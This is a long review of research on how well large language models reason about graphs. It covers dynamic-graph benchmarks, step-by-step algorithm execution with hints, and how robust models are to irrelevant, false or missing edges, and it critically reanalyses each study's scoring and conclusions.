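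### Why a lookup scored 2%

"When link" should be one of the easiest tasks, since the model only has to find an edge and copy its third number. Yet GPT-3.5 scored 2.3% zero-shot, slightly below guessing. It scored 68.0% on "when triadic closure", which requires finding three edges and taking the latest of their times. It could hardly do that if it couldn't look up the time of one edge, so its low score on "when link" most likely came from misinterpreting the question or the expected answer format, rather than from an inability to reason.

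The guessing baselines suggest what models may have misunderstood. The baseline for "when link" is 3.2%, or 1 in 31, and five time steps can form 31 non-empty sets. The baseline for "when connect" is 1 in 5. So the correct answer was apparently a set of times for "when link" and a single time for "when connect". A model might have misread "when link" by assuming that edges last, as they do in "when connect". If two nodes were linked at time 1, it would then list times 1, 2, 3 and 4 and score zero. Other misreadings are possible. Garbled replies are a less likely cause, because the scoring program could parse all of GPT-3.5's answers to "when link", though that result appears to cover only the default one-shot prompt.

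One worked example raised accuracy to 33.7%, perhaps because it showed the model what an answer looks like. Adding written reasoning to the prompt brought accuracy back down to 10.3%.

The same ranking of prompts held for two other kinds of random graph, one with built-in communities and one that grows by a process resembling a spreading fire. Zero-shot accuracy was 7.7% and 5.3% on these, and one-shot accuracy was 46.0% and 48.0%. (Those one-shot scores are 12 to 14 points above the score on Erdős–Rényi graphs with a similar number of edges. This sits awkwardly with the paper's conclusion that the way the graph is generated makes little difference.)

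### "Think" and "pick"

Many neural networks for dynamic graphs process time and structure separately. Zhang and colleagues borrowed the idea for a prompting method called Disentangled Spatial-Temporal Thoughts, or DST2, which adds a short instruction to the one-shot prompt. They tried four wordings:

| Added instruction | When link | When triadic closure | Average of the other seven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
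| None | 33.7 | 73.0 | 52.1 |
| Think about nodes and then time | 40.0 | 74.0 | 52.2 |
| Think about time and then nodes | 37.3 | 73.3 | 51.7 |
| Pick nodes and then time | 59.3 | 68.0 | 52.0 |
| Pick time and then nodes | 76.7 | 68.7 | 51.9 |

The third and fifth rows separate time from nodes in the same way and in the same order. They differ in one verb, but their scores on "when link" are 39 points apart. Separating the two dimensions therefore can't explain most of the gain. My best guess is that "pick" pushes the model towards selecting one time, which would help if the problem was the form of the answer.

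Zhang and colleagues credit the gain to handling time before nodes. Putting time first added 17 points with "pick" but made no clear difference with "think".

On tasks other than "when link", the added instructions had little effect. Both "pick" versions lowered the score on "when triadic closure" by 4 or 5 points, which may be chance, and no instruction changed the score on any of the other seven tasks by as much as 3 points. The gains the paper reports on most tasks depend on choosing the best of four wordings separately for each task, and outside "when link" the largest such gain is 2.6 points.

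Rewriting the prompt more thoroughly had a bigger effect. Zhang and colleagues asked for a node's neighbours at a given time and got 34% accuracy with their own prompt, compared with 18% using the method from NLGraph and 22% using the one from GPT4Graph, both benchmarks for static graphs. On a network of Enron emails, their prompt scored 45%, NLGraph's method 19% and GPT4Graph's 30%. On a network of flights, GPT4Graph's method did as well as their prompt, at 47%.

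### Larger graphs and longer time spans

The results for different graph sizes measure difficulty, not brittleness. All of them use one-shot prompts:

| Task | 5 nodes | 10 nodes | 20 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| When link | 68.0 | 33.7 | 40.3 |
| When connect | 97.7 | 77.0 | 17.7 |
| When triadic closure | 52.7 | 73.0 | 63.3 |
| Neighbours at a time | 86.0 | 34.0 | 17.7 |
| Neighbours from a time on | 42.3 | 15.7 | 2.0 |
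| Check triadic closure | 69.0 | 66.7 | 64.3 |
| Check temporal path | 58.7 | 63.7 | 57.0 |
| Find temporal path | 79.0 | 78.3 | 85.0 |
| Sort edges | 78.0 | 29.3 | 0.0 |

Because p stays at 0.3, the number of edges grows from about 3 to about 57, much faster than the number of nodes. Sorting about 57 edges is hard under exact match, which allows no mistakes.

The fall on "when connect" is the most striking, and the final score is even worse than a comparison with the 20% chance rate suggests. In a 20-node graph, about 11 edges arrive at each time step, so most pairs become connected within the first two or three steps. Always answering with the second time step would probably beat both 20% and GPT-3.5's score.

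"Find temporal path", by contrast, got easier as graphs grew larger, became denser or covered more time steps. Any valid path from the starting node counts as correct, and by the paper's definition a single edge is a chronological path. If the scorer accepts single edges, the model only needs to copy one that touches the starting node, and a larger graph has more of them. Accuracy on the two yes/no tasks barely changed with size, partly because it had little room to fall. On "check temporal path", GPT-3.5 never scored more than 14 points above guessing.

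Higher density lowered accuracy on most other tasks. In tests with 10 to 30 time steps, raising p from 0.3 to 0.7 cut accuracy on "when link" from 48% to 27%. The number of time steps had less effect, except on "neighbours at a time", where accuracy dropped sharply between one time step and two and then stayed roughly flat. The model can ignore time when every edge has the same one, but with two or more time steps it has to filter the edges, and that filtering is much the same whether there are two or ten.

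### Unreadable answers and unfamiliar times

Zhang and colleagues also tested four open models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, and some of the models' failures had little to do with graphs. The scoring program could parse only 21% of Llama 2 13B's answers about neighbours at a given time and only 10% of Vicuna 7B's sorted lists, so accuracy couldn't exceed those figures however well the models understood the questions. On other tasks, the program could parse nearly all of these models' answers, but most were still wrong.

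CodeLlama 13B, a version of Llama 2 with further training on code, did much better than Llama 2 on most tasks and beat GPT-3.5 on "when link". Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on code teaches a model about structure and sequence. But all of CodeLlama's answers about neighbours at a given time were readable, so part of its advantage on that task may come from better formatting.

In two small tests with CodeLlama, LLM4DyG changed the text of the graph instead of the instructions. Accuracy on the "when triadic closure" task was 59% with times written as small integers, 47% with dates such as 20200101, and 35% with Unix timestamps, which count the seconds since 1970. Accuracy on the yes/no version hardly changed (56%, 57% and 53%), which makes sense because its answer doesn't depend on the times. The order of events is the same in all three formats, but long timestamps are harder to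 compare and copy, so some loss is unsurprising. Replacing node numbers with people's names raised accuracy from 59% to 68%, which could be noise if the test had the usual 100 questions.

The study always gave the graph data as a list of triples and did not add false edges or remove true ones.

### Newer models

In *GraphTeam*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2024) reran the nine tasks with GPT-4o-mini as a baseline for a system that writes code. GPT-4o-mini averaged 58.0%, not far above GPT-3.5's 52.4% with one-shot prompts, while the code-writing system averaged 94.8%. GPT-4o-mini also scored 58.0% on the "when link" task.

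The same model did far better on a close relative of that task. Hao, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMTM*, used graphs in which edges can disappear as well as appear, and asked when two nodes are first linked and first unlinked. They kept the LLM4DyG defaults of ten nodes, p = 0.3 and five time steps. Here are some zero-shot accuracies, in percent:

| Model | Link and unlink times | Edges present at a time | Sort events |
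|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 98 | 71 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 93 | 38 | 46 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100 | 100 | 94 |
| o3 | 100 | 96 | 100 |

In this test, GPT-4o-mini had to find two times and did so with 98% accuracy. The two studies differ in more than wording, but the difficulty of the lookup can't easily explain a 40-point gap in this direction, which supports the view that the original "when link" question was confusing. DeepSeek-R1 and o3, reasoning models from 2025 that write a long chain of thought by default, had almost no trouble with any of these tasks.

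A worked example with a chain of thought gave GPT-3.5 its worst sorting score, but it gave the best sorting score for all five open models that Hao and colleagues tested with all four prompt styles. It raised Qwen2.5 32B from 46% to 63%, and QwQ 32B, a reasoning model, from 87% to 95%. Their examples contained reasoning steps tailored to each task, so the prompts called "one-shot chain of thought" may be quite different in the two studies.

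The best prompt style depended on the task, even for a single model. The tailored example raised Qwen2.5 32B's score from 38% to 80% on listing the edges present at a given time. On a much harder task, counting nine kinds of small pattern in a 20-node graph, the same model scored 25% with a plain worked example and 6% with a chain of thought added. o3 had better basic skills but still scored only 2% on that task zero-shot.

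Large graphs remain an obstacle when models work from text alone. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AdaSTORM*, gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash dynamic graphs of 500 to 1,000 nodes. It scored 0% on counting connected components, counting patterns and identifying communities. The community test is harsh because answers must match the output of one particular algorithm. The model scored 53% to 65% on yes/no questions about whether one node can reach another through time, compared with 50% for guessing.

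Their own system cuts the graph into pieces and uses separate model calls for structure and for time, an idea they take partly from DST2. With a 32-billion-parameter model, it answered 72% of the reachability questions correctly at 1,000 nodes. In a separate comparison, a structure agent and a time agent working together beat a single agent even when the graph was not cut up. This is better evidence for separating time from structure than the DST2 prompts provide, because each agent actually handles only part of the problem.

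None of these studies isolates the effect of wording by asking the same question about the same graph in many paraphrases. *GraphOmni* (Xu, Jian and colleagues, 2025) compares nine prompt schemes, but the schemes also differ in how much help they give, and the stories in GRAIN add a setting and sometimes irrelevant details. The closest recent comparison is in *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), where models that answered by writing code lost between 0 and 12.6 points when the task description was implicit instead of explicit.

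## Intermediate steps and added hints: the MAGMA tests

In *Are Large-Language Models Graph Algorithmic Reasoners?*, Taylor, Cuturrufo and colleagues (2024) tested models on their benchmark, MAGMA (Multistep AlgorithMic reAsoning). They gave the models the correct earlier steps of an algorithm and asked for the next one. In one version, they also added correct notes about the algorithm's state, and accuracy fell.

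### Dijkstra's algorithm, one step at a time

MAGMA covers five standard algorithms. Breadth-first search lists the nodes reachable from a source node, and depth-first search finds connected components, the separate pieces of a graph. Dijkstra's algorithm finds the shortest distances from one source in a weighted graph, while Floyd-Warshall finds them between all pairs of nodes. Prim's algorithm builds a minimum spanning tree, the set of edges with the lowest total weight that connects every node. The graphs are random, with 5 to 15, 20 or 50 nodes and, on average, an edge between half of all pairs.

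The paper's Dijkstra example has edges 0-1 of weight 8, 0-2 of weight 7 and 2-3 of weight 10, with node 1 as the source. The algorithm repeatedly takes the nearest node it has not yet processed and checks whether that node offers a shorter route to its neighbours:

| Node processed | New distance | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | None | `[]` |
| 1 | 8 to node 0 | `[(1, 0, 8)]` |
| 0 | 8 + 7 = 15 to node 2 | `[(1, 0, 8), (1, 2, 15)]` |
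| 2 | 15 + 10 = 25 to node 3 | `[(1, 0, 8), (1, 2, 15), (1, 3, 25)]` |

The prompt repeats the question "What are the distances between each pair of nodes?" at every step. A literal answer would list all six distances, but the expected first answer is an empty list. A model that immediately gave the three correct distances from node 1 would score zero on the first three steps.

Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned models on three forms of these problems. In the answer-only form, the model gives only the final answer. In the intermediate-steps form, it gives each partial answer in turn. The hints form keeps these steps and adds descriptions of the algorithm's state to the prompts, such as which nodes are waiting in its queue.

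At test time, the prompt for each step contains the correct answers to all earlier steps (teacher forcing), so a mistake at one step can't cause mistakes at later ones. A model can also score by copying the previous answer when nothing has changed. In the paper's Floyd-Warshall example, all three expected answers are identical. The paper gives no score for a program that always copies the previous answer, so it is hard to tell how much copying helped.

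### Accuracy by step

This table gives percentage accuracy on intermediate steps, then on all steps including the last. Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B on intermediate steps, starting from the "Instruct" versions, which were already trained to follow instructions. They did not fine-tune GPT-4o, but it could write out its reasoning.

| Algorithm | Nodes | GPT-4o | Llama-3 8B | Mistral 7B |
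|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 5 | 12.5 / 30.3 | 93.3 / 93.5 | 61.7 / 63.8 |
| | 15 | 8.9 / 14.2 | 38.6 / 40.3 | 34.8 / 48.1 |
| Depth-first search | 5 | 0.5 / 11.2 | 74.0 / 77.6 | 82.5 / 83.6 |
| | 15 | 0.1 / 0.8 | 77.2 / 68.3 | 51.4 / 48.1 |
| Dijkstra | 5 | 28.7 / 30.3 | 61.3 / 65.0 | 78.8 / 78.4 |
| | 15 | 0.8 / 0.7 | 58.6 / 61.2 | 27.4 / 29.5 |
| Floyd-Warshall | 5 | 19.5 / 20.0 | 64.7 / 65.0 | 43.3 / 48.0 |
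| | 15 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 30.9 / 28.5 | 10.9 / 10.3 |
| Prim | 5 | 12.6 / 13.2 | 63.4 / 67.2 | 53.9 / 56.6 |
| | 15 | 0.2 / 0.2 | 54.3 / 56.9 | 18.1 / 20.4 |

The second number, which the paper calls "trajectory accuracy", is an average over steps, not the share of runs with every step right, so it can be higher than the first number. If Llama-3 got each of about 15 Dijkstra steps right independently with probability 0.59, it would complete fewer than one run in a thousand without an error.

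Fine-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters beat GPT-4o throughout the table. Taylor and colleagues conclude that even relatively small models benefit greatly from fine-tuning. They may be right, but the intermediate scores are a poor test of this, because fine-tuning also taught the models which partial answer MAGMA expects at each step.

Final answers make a fairer comparison. The paper reports final-step accuracy only in charts, but it can be calculated from the table for two algorithms. In the paper's example, depth-first search takes one step per node. If that holds generally, GPT-4o got the right final answer on 54% of five-node graphs and Mistral on 88%, even though GPT-4o got only 0.5% of the intermediate steps right. With 15 nodes, GPT-4o got about 11% of final answers right and Mistral about 2%, so Mistral, the fine-tuned model, no longer had an advantage. Llama-3's figures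 don't fit this step count. On Floyd-Warshall with five nodes, the same method gives 22% for GPT-4o, 62% for Mistral and 66% for Llama-3.

Training on intermediate steps improved average final-step accuracy on most of the algorithms compared with answer-only training, but not on breadth-first search. The final answer for breadth-first search is easy here because about 99.9% of 15-node graphs with this density are connected, so a model can list every node. On depth-first search, Taylor and colleagues report that the final answer got somewhat worse as the intermediate steps improved.

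The appendix tables need some caution:

- With ten nodes, three of the four models trained on intermediate steps score exactly 0.00 on all five algorithms, though they do much better on nine and eleven nodes. This looks like a failed run or missing data.
- Many scores for 50 nodes match those for 20 nodes almost exactly. Llama-3's intermediate score on breadth-first search is 38.57% for 15, 20 and 50 nodes alike.
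- The version of Mistral without instruction training scores 58.0% on Floyd-Warshall with six nodes, 9.6% with seven and 35.0% with eight. Difficulty can't explain a dip like that, so training runs probably varied a lot.

### Why would a correct hint hurt?

In breadth-first search, a hint gives the queue, the node that the algorithm takes from it, and that node's unvisited neighbours. In one example, the source is node 3 and the hint lists its unvisited neighbours as 0 and 1. This is also the expected answer at that step, so the model could copy it from the hint. The Dijkstra hints are less direct, but they show which nodes the algorithm has visited and which are waiting.

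Taylor and colleagues found that the hints lowered average accuracy on intermediate steps, even though they were correct and relevant. They describe the models as sensitive to extraneous information, but "extraneous" is an odd word for these hints. A procedure could have ignored them and solved the same problem, or used them to do less work.

The size of the effect is hard to establish because the result appears in a chart, and none of the appendix tables has a row labelled as the hints condition. The existing labels are also doubtful, since the tables list Llama-3 Instruct twice under "output only", and some other "output only" rows closely match the intermediate-steps rows. For example, on Dijkstra's intermediate steps with 15 nodes, Llama-3 without instruction training scores 53.3% in the "output only" row and 52.9% in the intermediate-steps row, although the paper says that models trained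 on intermediate steps are vastly better at them. Some of the "output only" rows may belong to the hints condition, in which case hints made little difference to some models.

If the effect is real, longer prompts may be one cause. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted irrelevant text between a problem's facts and its question. At 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1 8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word, but its accuracy on them had dropped by 24.2%. Blank space also lowered accuracy in several of their tests. They also tested Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3, one of the models in MAGMA. But Du, Tian and colleagues added thousands of tokens, whereas a MAGMA hint for a small graph takes perhaps a few dozen per step. If length were the main cause, the harm should be small on five-node graphs and grow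 with graph size, but an average over all sizes can't show whether it did.

An unfamiliar format is a less likely cause, because the hints models were fine-tuned on prompts with hints. The comparison is therefore between separately trained models, so it isn't a clean measure of brittleness. Hints may have made the task harder to learn from 1,000 training graphs, or the hints models may have had unlucky training runs. Each Llama and Mistral score is an average of only two runs.

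Distraction remains a plausible explanation, because a hint puts several extra lists of node numbers next to the list the model has to extend, and the model could copy from the wrong one. MAGMA can't separate this from the effects of input length or training. Researchers could separate them by testing one trained model on the same problems with correct hints, with meaningless filler of the same length, and with nothing added. Adding irrelevant or false edges is a different test, because such edges don't help the model with the next step.

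The earlier work that the paper cites in support of its finding is only loosely related to it. In *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Causal Regularisation*, Bevilacqua, Nikiforou and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks to execute algorithms on inputs larger than those seen in training, rather than adding explanatory text to a language model's prompt. *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks* (2022) found that hints mostly lowered graph networks' accuracy on unfamiliar data, but those networks had to learn to predict the hints as well as the answer, whereas MAGMA supplies its hints in the prompt.

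### Wrong answers and wrong formats

MAGMA scores answers by exact match, so some failures come from formatting rather than the algorithm. Each answer must begin with a prefix such as "Distances:" and is marked wrong without it. Taylor and colleagues say that missing prefixes were a consistent problem for all the models. They also count invalid items, such as "node1" instead of the number 1. The prompt for breadth-first search describes the output format as a list of "node1, node2", so a model could make this mistake by following the template too literally.

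Invalid items were less common overall, but relatively frequent on depth-first search. The paper's example prompt for that algorithm specifies no output format. The expected answers also put a component in round brackets at the intermediate steps but in square brackets at the last step. This may explain why GPT-4o got only 11% of final answers right with 15 nodes, even though almost every correct answer there is a single component containing all the nodes, which should not be hard to find in such a dense graph.

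The breadth-first search examples are inconsistent about whether a source node can reach itself. One leaves the source out of the final answer, and another includes it. If the test data has the same inconsistency, a model could be marked wrong on some questions whichever convention it follows.

The remaining error types are missing nodes or edges and invented ones. Answer-only models made both mistakes more often than models trained on intermediate steps. They invented items more often than they left them out, perhaps because they gave the final answer when the benchmark required a partial one. These counts include every missing or invented item but only the first format error in each answer, so they don't show what share of failures came from formatting. The published tables report only exact-match results.

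MAGMA also provides little evidence about other ways of writing the graph, because every prompt uses a sorted edge list and no test shuffles the edges, renames the nodes or changes the data structure. GPT-4o's scores come from a single run. Taylor and colleagues warn that their results may depend on how they worded the questions, and the Dijkstra question is an example of this risk.

### Without the correct steps

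Podstawski (2026), in *Closed-Loop Graph Algorithm Execution with Small Language Models*, measured what teacher forcing hides. He fine-tuned two small models on one algorithm at a time and tested them on 150 graphs of 20 to 30 nodes. At each step the model chose an action, such as which node to visit next, and ordinary software updated the state. He scored the individual steps with a correct state supplied, and then let the model run from start to finish on the results of its own choices. These are the percentages of correct steps and correct complete runs:

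| Algorithm | Llama 3.2 1B: steps | Complete runs | Qwen2.5 1.5B: steps | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 99.9 | 97.3 | 97.0 | 95.3 |
| Depth-first search | 99.8 | 96.0 | 97.0 | 94.0 |
| Colouring | 98.8 | 80.0 | 99.2 | 86.0 |
| Borůvka | 92.7 | 21.3 | 92.9 | 25.3 |
| Dijkstra | 83.5 | 13.3 | 86.7 | 17.3 |
| Prim | 93.9 | 41.3 | 87.7 | 14.7 |

(Colouring gives neighbouring nodes different colours, and Borůvka is another way to build a minimum spanning tree.)

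A low rate of fully correct runs doesn't prove that early errors caused later ones. If Llama's errors on Dijkstra had been independent, only about 1% of its runs, at about 25 steps each, would have been fully correct. In fact 13% were, so the errors were probably concentrated in certain graphs. Podstawski makes the same point about Qwen's results on breadth-first search, where 97% of steps and 95% of complete runs were correct.

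Every prompt in his study described the algorithm's current state, much as MAGMA's hints do, and the fine-tuned models handled breadth-first and depth-first search well. He tested no prompts without the state, so this doesn't contradict MAGMA, but it shows that a small model can do well with state information in the prompt. Before fine-tuning, neither model completed a run correctly in 1,800 attempts, with or without a chain of thought.

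In *GraphStateEval*, Kapoor, Kumar and colleagues went further and made Gemma 3 12B keep track of the state itself, writing out the queue, the visited nodes and other details at every step, with no corrections. It did this almost perfectly on simple paths, but much less well on sparse random graphs with more than about six nodes. It also often reached the right final answer after writing an incorrect state. They call this "algorithmic reward hacking", but a model can also get the answer by an easier route, as with connected graphs in MAGMA. They tested one model with one random seed and describe the results as exploratory.

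Work outside graphs suggests that newer models cope better with their own mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) asked models to keep a running total over many turns and planted errors in the record of their earlier answers. More planted errors led to more new ones, even in large models. Even with an entirely correct record, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, so correct steps don't remove every effect of a long history. The planted errors did not affect models that reasoned before answering, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

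## Irrelevant, false and missing edges

MAGMA's hints were true and directly relevant to the question. Other researchers have added edges that don't affect the answer, added false edges, or removed true ones, and they often call all three "noise". Some also test clean graphs whose text suggests the wrong answer. These four conditions measure different things, as the five-node graph from the first section shows. Its edges are 0-1, 1-2, 2-3 and 1-3, and node 4 has none.

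| Change | Distance from 0 to 3 | Is the whole graph connected? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | No |
| Add edge 2-4 | 2 | Yes |
| Add a false edge 0-3 | 1 | No |
| Delete edge 2-3 | 2 | No |
| Delete edge 1-3 | 3 | No |
| Delete edge 0-1 | No path | No |

Whether an edge is irrelevant depends on the question. Edge 2-4 is a distractor for the distance question, and a model is brittle if it gets the distance right without the edge but wrong with it. The same edge changes the answer to the connectedness question.

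With the false edge 0-3, by contrast, a model that answers 1 has read the text correctly, but an experimenter who scores the answer against the true graph will mark it wrong. No reader could work out the true distance without knowing which edge was false. Deleting edge 1-3 causes the same problem, because the text then describes a graph in which the distance is 3.

A clean graph with a misleading pattern has nothing added or removed, so it is a different problem, possibly a harder one. A low score on it may show that the model relies on a shortcut. Only irrelevant edges test brittleness, although they also give any solver more text to search.

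### Chains and cliques

*Can Language Models Solve Graph Problems in Natural Language?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2023) introduced NLGraph, one of the first benchmarks of this kind. Its standard version has 5,902 problems in eight tasks, from checking whether two nodes are connected to simulating a graph neural network. The main model tested, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, scored up to 85% on ordinary connectivity questions. Wang and colleagues suspected that it might be relying on how often each node was mentioned, because a node with many edges appears often in the prompt and is also more likely to be connected to any other node.

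They wrote two sets of 120 questions on which counting mentions gives the wrong answer. In the chain set, each graph is made up of separate chains, and the question is about the two ends of one chain. In the clique set, each graph is made up of dense clusters with no edges between them, and the question is about two nodes in different clusters. Here is a small example of each:

```
Chain    (0, 1), (1, 2), (2, 3), (3, 4)
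         Are 0 and 4 connected? Yes, though each appears only once.

Cliques  (0, 1), (1, 2), (0, 2), (3, 4), (4, 5), (3, 5)
         Are 0 and 5 connected? No, though each appears twice.
```

These are the accuracies in percent:

| Prompt | Ordinary graphs | Chains | Cliques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 74.7 | 51.7 | 60.8 |
| Four worked examples | 83.3 | 45.0 | 73.3 |
| Four examples with chains of thought | 85.3 | 40.8 | 85.0 |
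| The same, majority vote of five replies | 82.7 | 44.2 | 83.3 |
| Zero-shot, chain of thought | 66.0 | 92.5 | 52.5 |
| Average | 78.4 | 54.8 | 71.0 |

Scores fell by more than 40% of their original value only on chains, with three of the five prompts, though the paper reports a drop of that size "across various settings". In percentage points, the drop exceeded 40 with only one prompt. Cliques lowered scores by 7 points on average, and by almost nothing when the worked examples included chains of thought.

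The correct answer is "yes" to every chain question and "no" to every clique question, so a bias towards either answer would also affect these scores. Zero-shot chain of thought seems to have biased the model towards "yes", which it answered to 92.5% of the chain questions and almost half of the clique questions. But a constant bias can't explain the 40.8% score on chains, because the model got 85.3% of ordinary questions right with the prompt that produced it. If the answer to half of those questions was "yes", as it is for NLGraph's connectivity questions overall, the model must have answered correctly for at least 71% of the connected pairs.

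The chain questions are also harder, so difficulty remains a possible explanation alongside counting mentions. The two ends of a chain are its most distant nodes, while connected nodes in a dense random graph are usually only a few steps apart.

Theoretical work supports the idea that models learn such shortcuts. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) studies a simplified version of the transformer, the type of network behind most LLMs. It proves that a simplified transformer with $L$ layers can work out connectivity in graphs with a diameter of up to $3^L$, which is 9 for two layers. Training on graphs within that limit pushes the network towards a correct algorithm, equivalent to computing powers of the adjacency matrix. Training on graphs beyond it pushes the network towards a rule of thumb based on node degrees. Standard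 transformers also learned the exact algorithm when their training graphs were kept within the limit. This makes mention-counting a plausible failure, though it doesn't show that text-davinci-003 relied on it.

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on only 19 problems. In one, GPT-3.5 linked two separate parts of a graph with an edge that did not exist, while GPT-4 correctly answered that there was no path.

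### Distractors that leave the solution alone

To test irrelevant material properly, an experimenter has to add it without touching the answer. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a neat way to do this in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* Their benchmark, GSM-DC, consists of arithmetic word problems generated from a graph of dependencies. Each node is a quantity, and an edge leads from one quantity to another that is calculated from it. The model sees only a story about supermarkets on various campuses, but the structure underneath looks like this:

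```
Solution path   A = 3,  B = A + 1,  C = 4 × B
Distractors     D = A + B + C,  E = 4
Question        What is C?
```

The program fixes the solution path first. It then adds distractors, which are unused quantities that may depend on the path (like D) or on nothing (like E). No quantity on the path depends on a distractor, so distractors can't change the answer. Finally, the program turns everything into sentences and shuffles them.

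Yang and colleagues tested six models on problems that took two to five steps to solve and contained 1 to 15 distractors, using 100 problems for each combination. All six models got worse as the number of distractors increased. On five-step problems, Grok-3-Beta got every step right in 43% of its solutions with 1 distractor and in 19% with 15. GPT-4.1 fell from 26% to 2%.

These figures probably overstate the damage, because the paper's definitions seem to count a solution as a failure if it works out D needlessly, even when it then gives the right value for C. Final-answer accuracy fell less, but it is a lenient measure. GSM-DC does its arithmetic modulo 5 (keeping only the remainder after division by 5), so a random guess is right one time in five.

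The effect was also stronger in longer solutions. Yang and colleagues describe the error rate $E$ with $m$ distractors as a rough power law,

$$E \propto m^{\delta},$$

and for Grok-3-Beta they estimate $\delta$ at 0.11 for two-step problems and 0.49 for five-step ones. Doubling the distractors would then multiply the errors by 1.08 and 1.40. It makes sense that a longer solution offers more chances to pick up a wrong quantity. The larger exponent can't be right for the accuracies above, though. Starting from an error rate of 57%, it predicts more than 200% with fifteen distractors. The actual rise, from 57% to 81%, corresponds to an exponent of about 0.13.

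Distractors also make the prompt longer, and GSM-DC has no condition with neutral filler of the same length. (The more recent *GraphNIAH* (2026) does compare kinds of padding, including a disconnected piece of graph, essays and code.)

Similar tests suggest that distractors also harm models that reason at length, but less. In *DAGGER* (2026), distractors in Bengali maths problems lowered scores by up to 40.7 points for models using an ordinary chain of thought and by 14 to 20 points for reasoning models, which used about nine times as many tokens. The most harmful distractors were about entities related to those in the question.

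### Seven ways to damage a family tree

False and conflicting edges often come from a model's mistakes in extracting a graph from ordinary text. Zhang, Alomrani and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting and Following Paths for Robust Relational Reasoning with Large Language Models*, designed Path-of-Thoughts with such mistakes in mind. It answers questions such as how two people in a story are related, or where one object lies relative to another. An LLM turns the story into a graph whose edges are labelled with relations such as "brother". An ordinary search program then finds every path between the two people, and either an LLM or a logic solver works out the relation along each path.

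To imitate extraction errors, they damaged family graphs in seven ways. Each one left intact the main chain, which is the path that gives the answer:

- reversing an edge between two irrelevant nodes
- attaching a new node by one edge
- attaching a new node by two edges, which may conflict
- adding an edge between two irrelevant nodes
- adding an edge between two nodes on the main chain
- changing the relation on an irrelevant edge
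- adding a separate pair of joined nodes

Extra edges between existing nodes, whether irrelevant or on the main chain, hurt the solver's performance most. The new edges had random relations, so they could contradict those already in the graph, and any contradiction could disrupt the solver even if it was irrelevant to the question.

In this test a logic program, not a language model, processed the damaged graphs, so the ranking only shows how contradictions affect that program. An LLM might well be unaffected by a contradiction that stops a solver, or fail on extra nodes that a solver handles easily.

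With a path search first, the solver was at least as accurate on all seven types as without one, and it stayed accurate as the damage increased. For most types, this is because the search discards whatever doesn't lie between the two people. The search doesn't remove an extra edge on the main chain, and that edge may produce a second, wrong answer. But the study accepts several answers if one of them is correct, so part of the benefit may come from lenient scoring.

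### Wrong and missing facts

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, such as (Gehry Tower, architect, Frank Gehry). *Large Language Models Can Better Understand Knowledge Graphs Than We Thought* (Dai, Hua and colleagues, 2024) gave ChatGPT and two sizes of Vicuna the facts needed to answer a question, along with varying numbers of true facts about neighbouring nodes. The extra facts lowered accuracy only slightly, and by less than rewriting the triples as prose did.

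This seems to conflict with GSM-DC, where irrelevant material seriously hurt performance, but differences between the tasks could explain the discrepancy. GSM-DC's distractors look just like the quantities on the solution path, and a single unnecessary calculation can ruin a model's score under its strict grading. In a question about a building's architect, a model has more clues to which facts matter, and it may already know the answer.

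Dai and colleagues then damaged the graphs, either deleting 10% to 90% of the nodes or replacing them with unrelated ones. These are the accuracies in percent on 2,000 questions from a dataset called LC-QuAD 2.0:

| Model | Intact | 50% deleted | 50% replaced | 90% deleted | 90% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 50.6 | 40.8 | 40.3 | 19.2 | 17.6 |
| Vicuna 13B | 43.0 | 34.6 | 35.1 | 18.5 | 17.5 |
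| Vicuna 7B | 32.8 | 27.8 | 26.0 | 13.2 | 12.0 |

They conclude that replacing nodes is more harmful than deleting them, and that larger models are less robust. The evidence for both claims is weak. On the two large datasets, ChatGPT's scores with deleted and replaced nodes never differ by more than 1.6 points. The gap is wider on the third dataset, which has only 64 questions. ChatGPT lost more points than Vicuna 7B, but it started with higher accuracy. With 90% of the nodes deleted, ChatGPT lost 62% of its original accuracy and Vicuna 7B lost 60%.

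Deleting and replacing the same share of nodes removes the same amount of true information, so the similar scores suggest that losing true facts lowered accuracy much more than adding false ones did. The models may also have answered partly from memory. When the answer is a node, deleting half the nodes should remove it about half the time, yet ChatGPT kept four-fifths of its accuracy.

### Removing links between similar papers

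The harm from missing edges depends on which ones are missing. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Exploring Graph Learning Tasks with Pure LLMs* on two citation networks, Cora and ArXiv, where the task is to identify a paper's subject. They removed either 20% to 100% of the edges between papers on the same subject or an equal number of edges at random. They compared DeepSeek V3 and a fine-tuned Llama 3B with three graph neural networks.

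Accuracy fell in both conditions, but faster when the links between similar papers were removed. A sensible method should behave this way. *Actions Speak Louder than Prompts* (Finkelshtein, Cucerzan and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 83% of Cora's links join papers on the same subject. Removing all of those leaves papers linked only to papers on other subjects. Removing the same number at random also leaves far fewer links, but most of them still join papers on the same subject.

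The two language models lost less accuracy than the graph networks, and the fine-tuned Llama lost the least. Wang, Dai and colleagues trained a new copy of Llama and of each graph network on every damaged version of the data, so the test measures how well these models can learn from a damaged graph. DeepSeek V3 was not trained on the damaged data.

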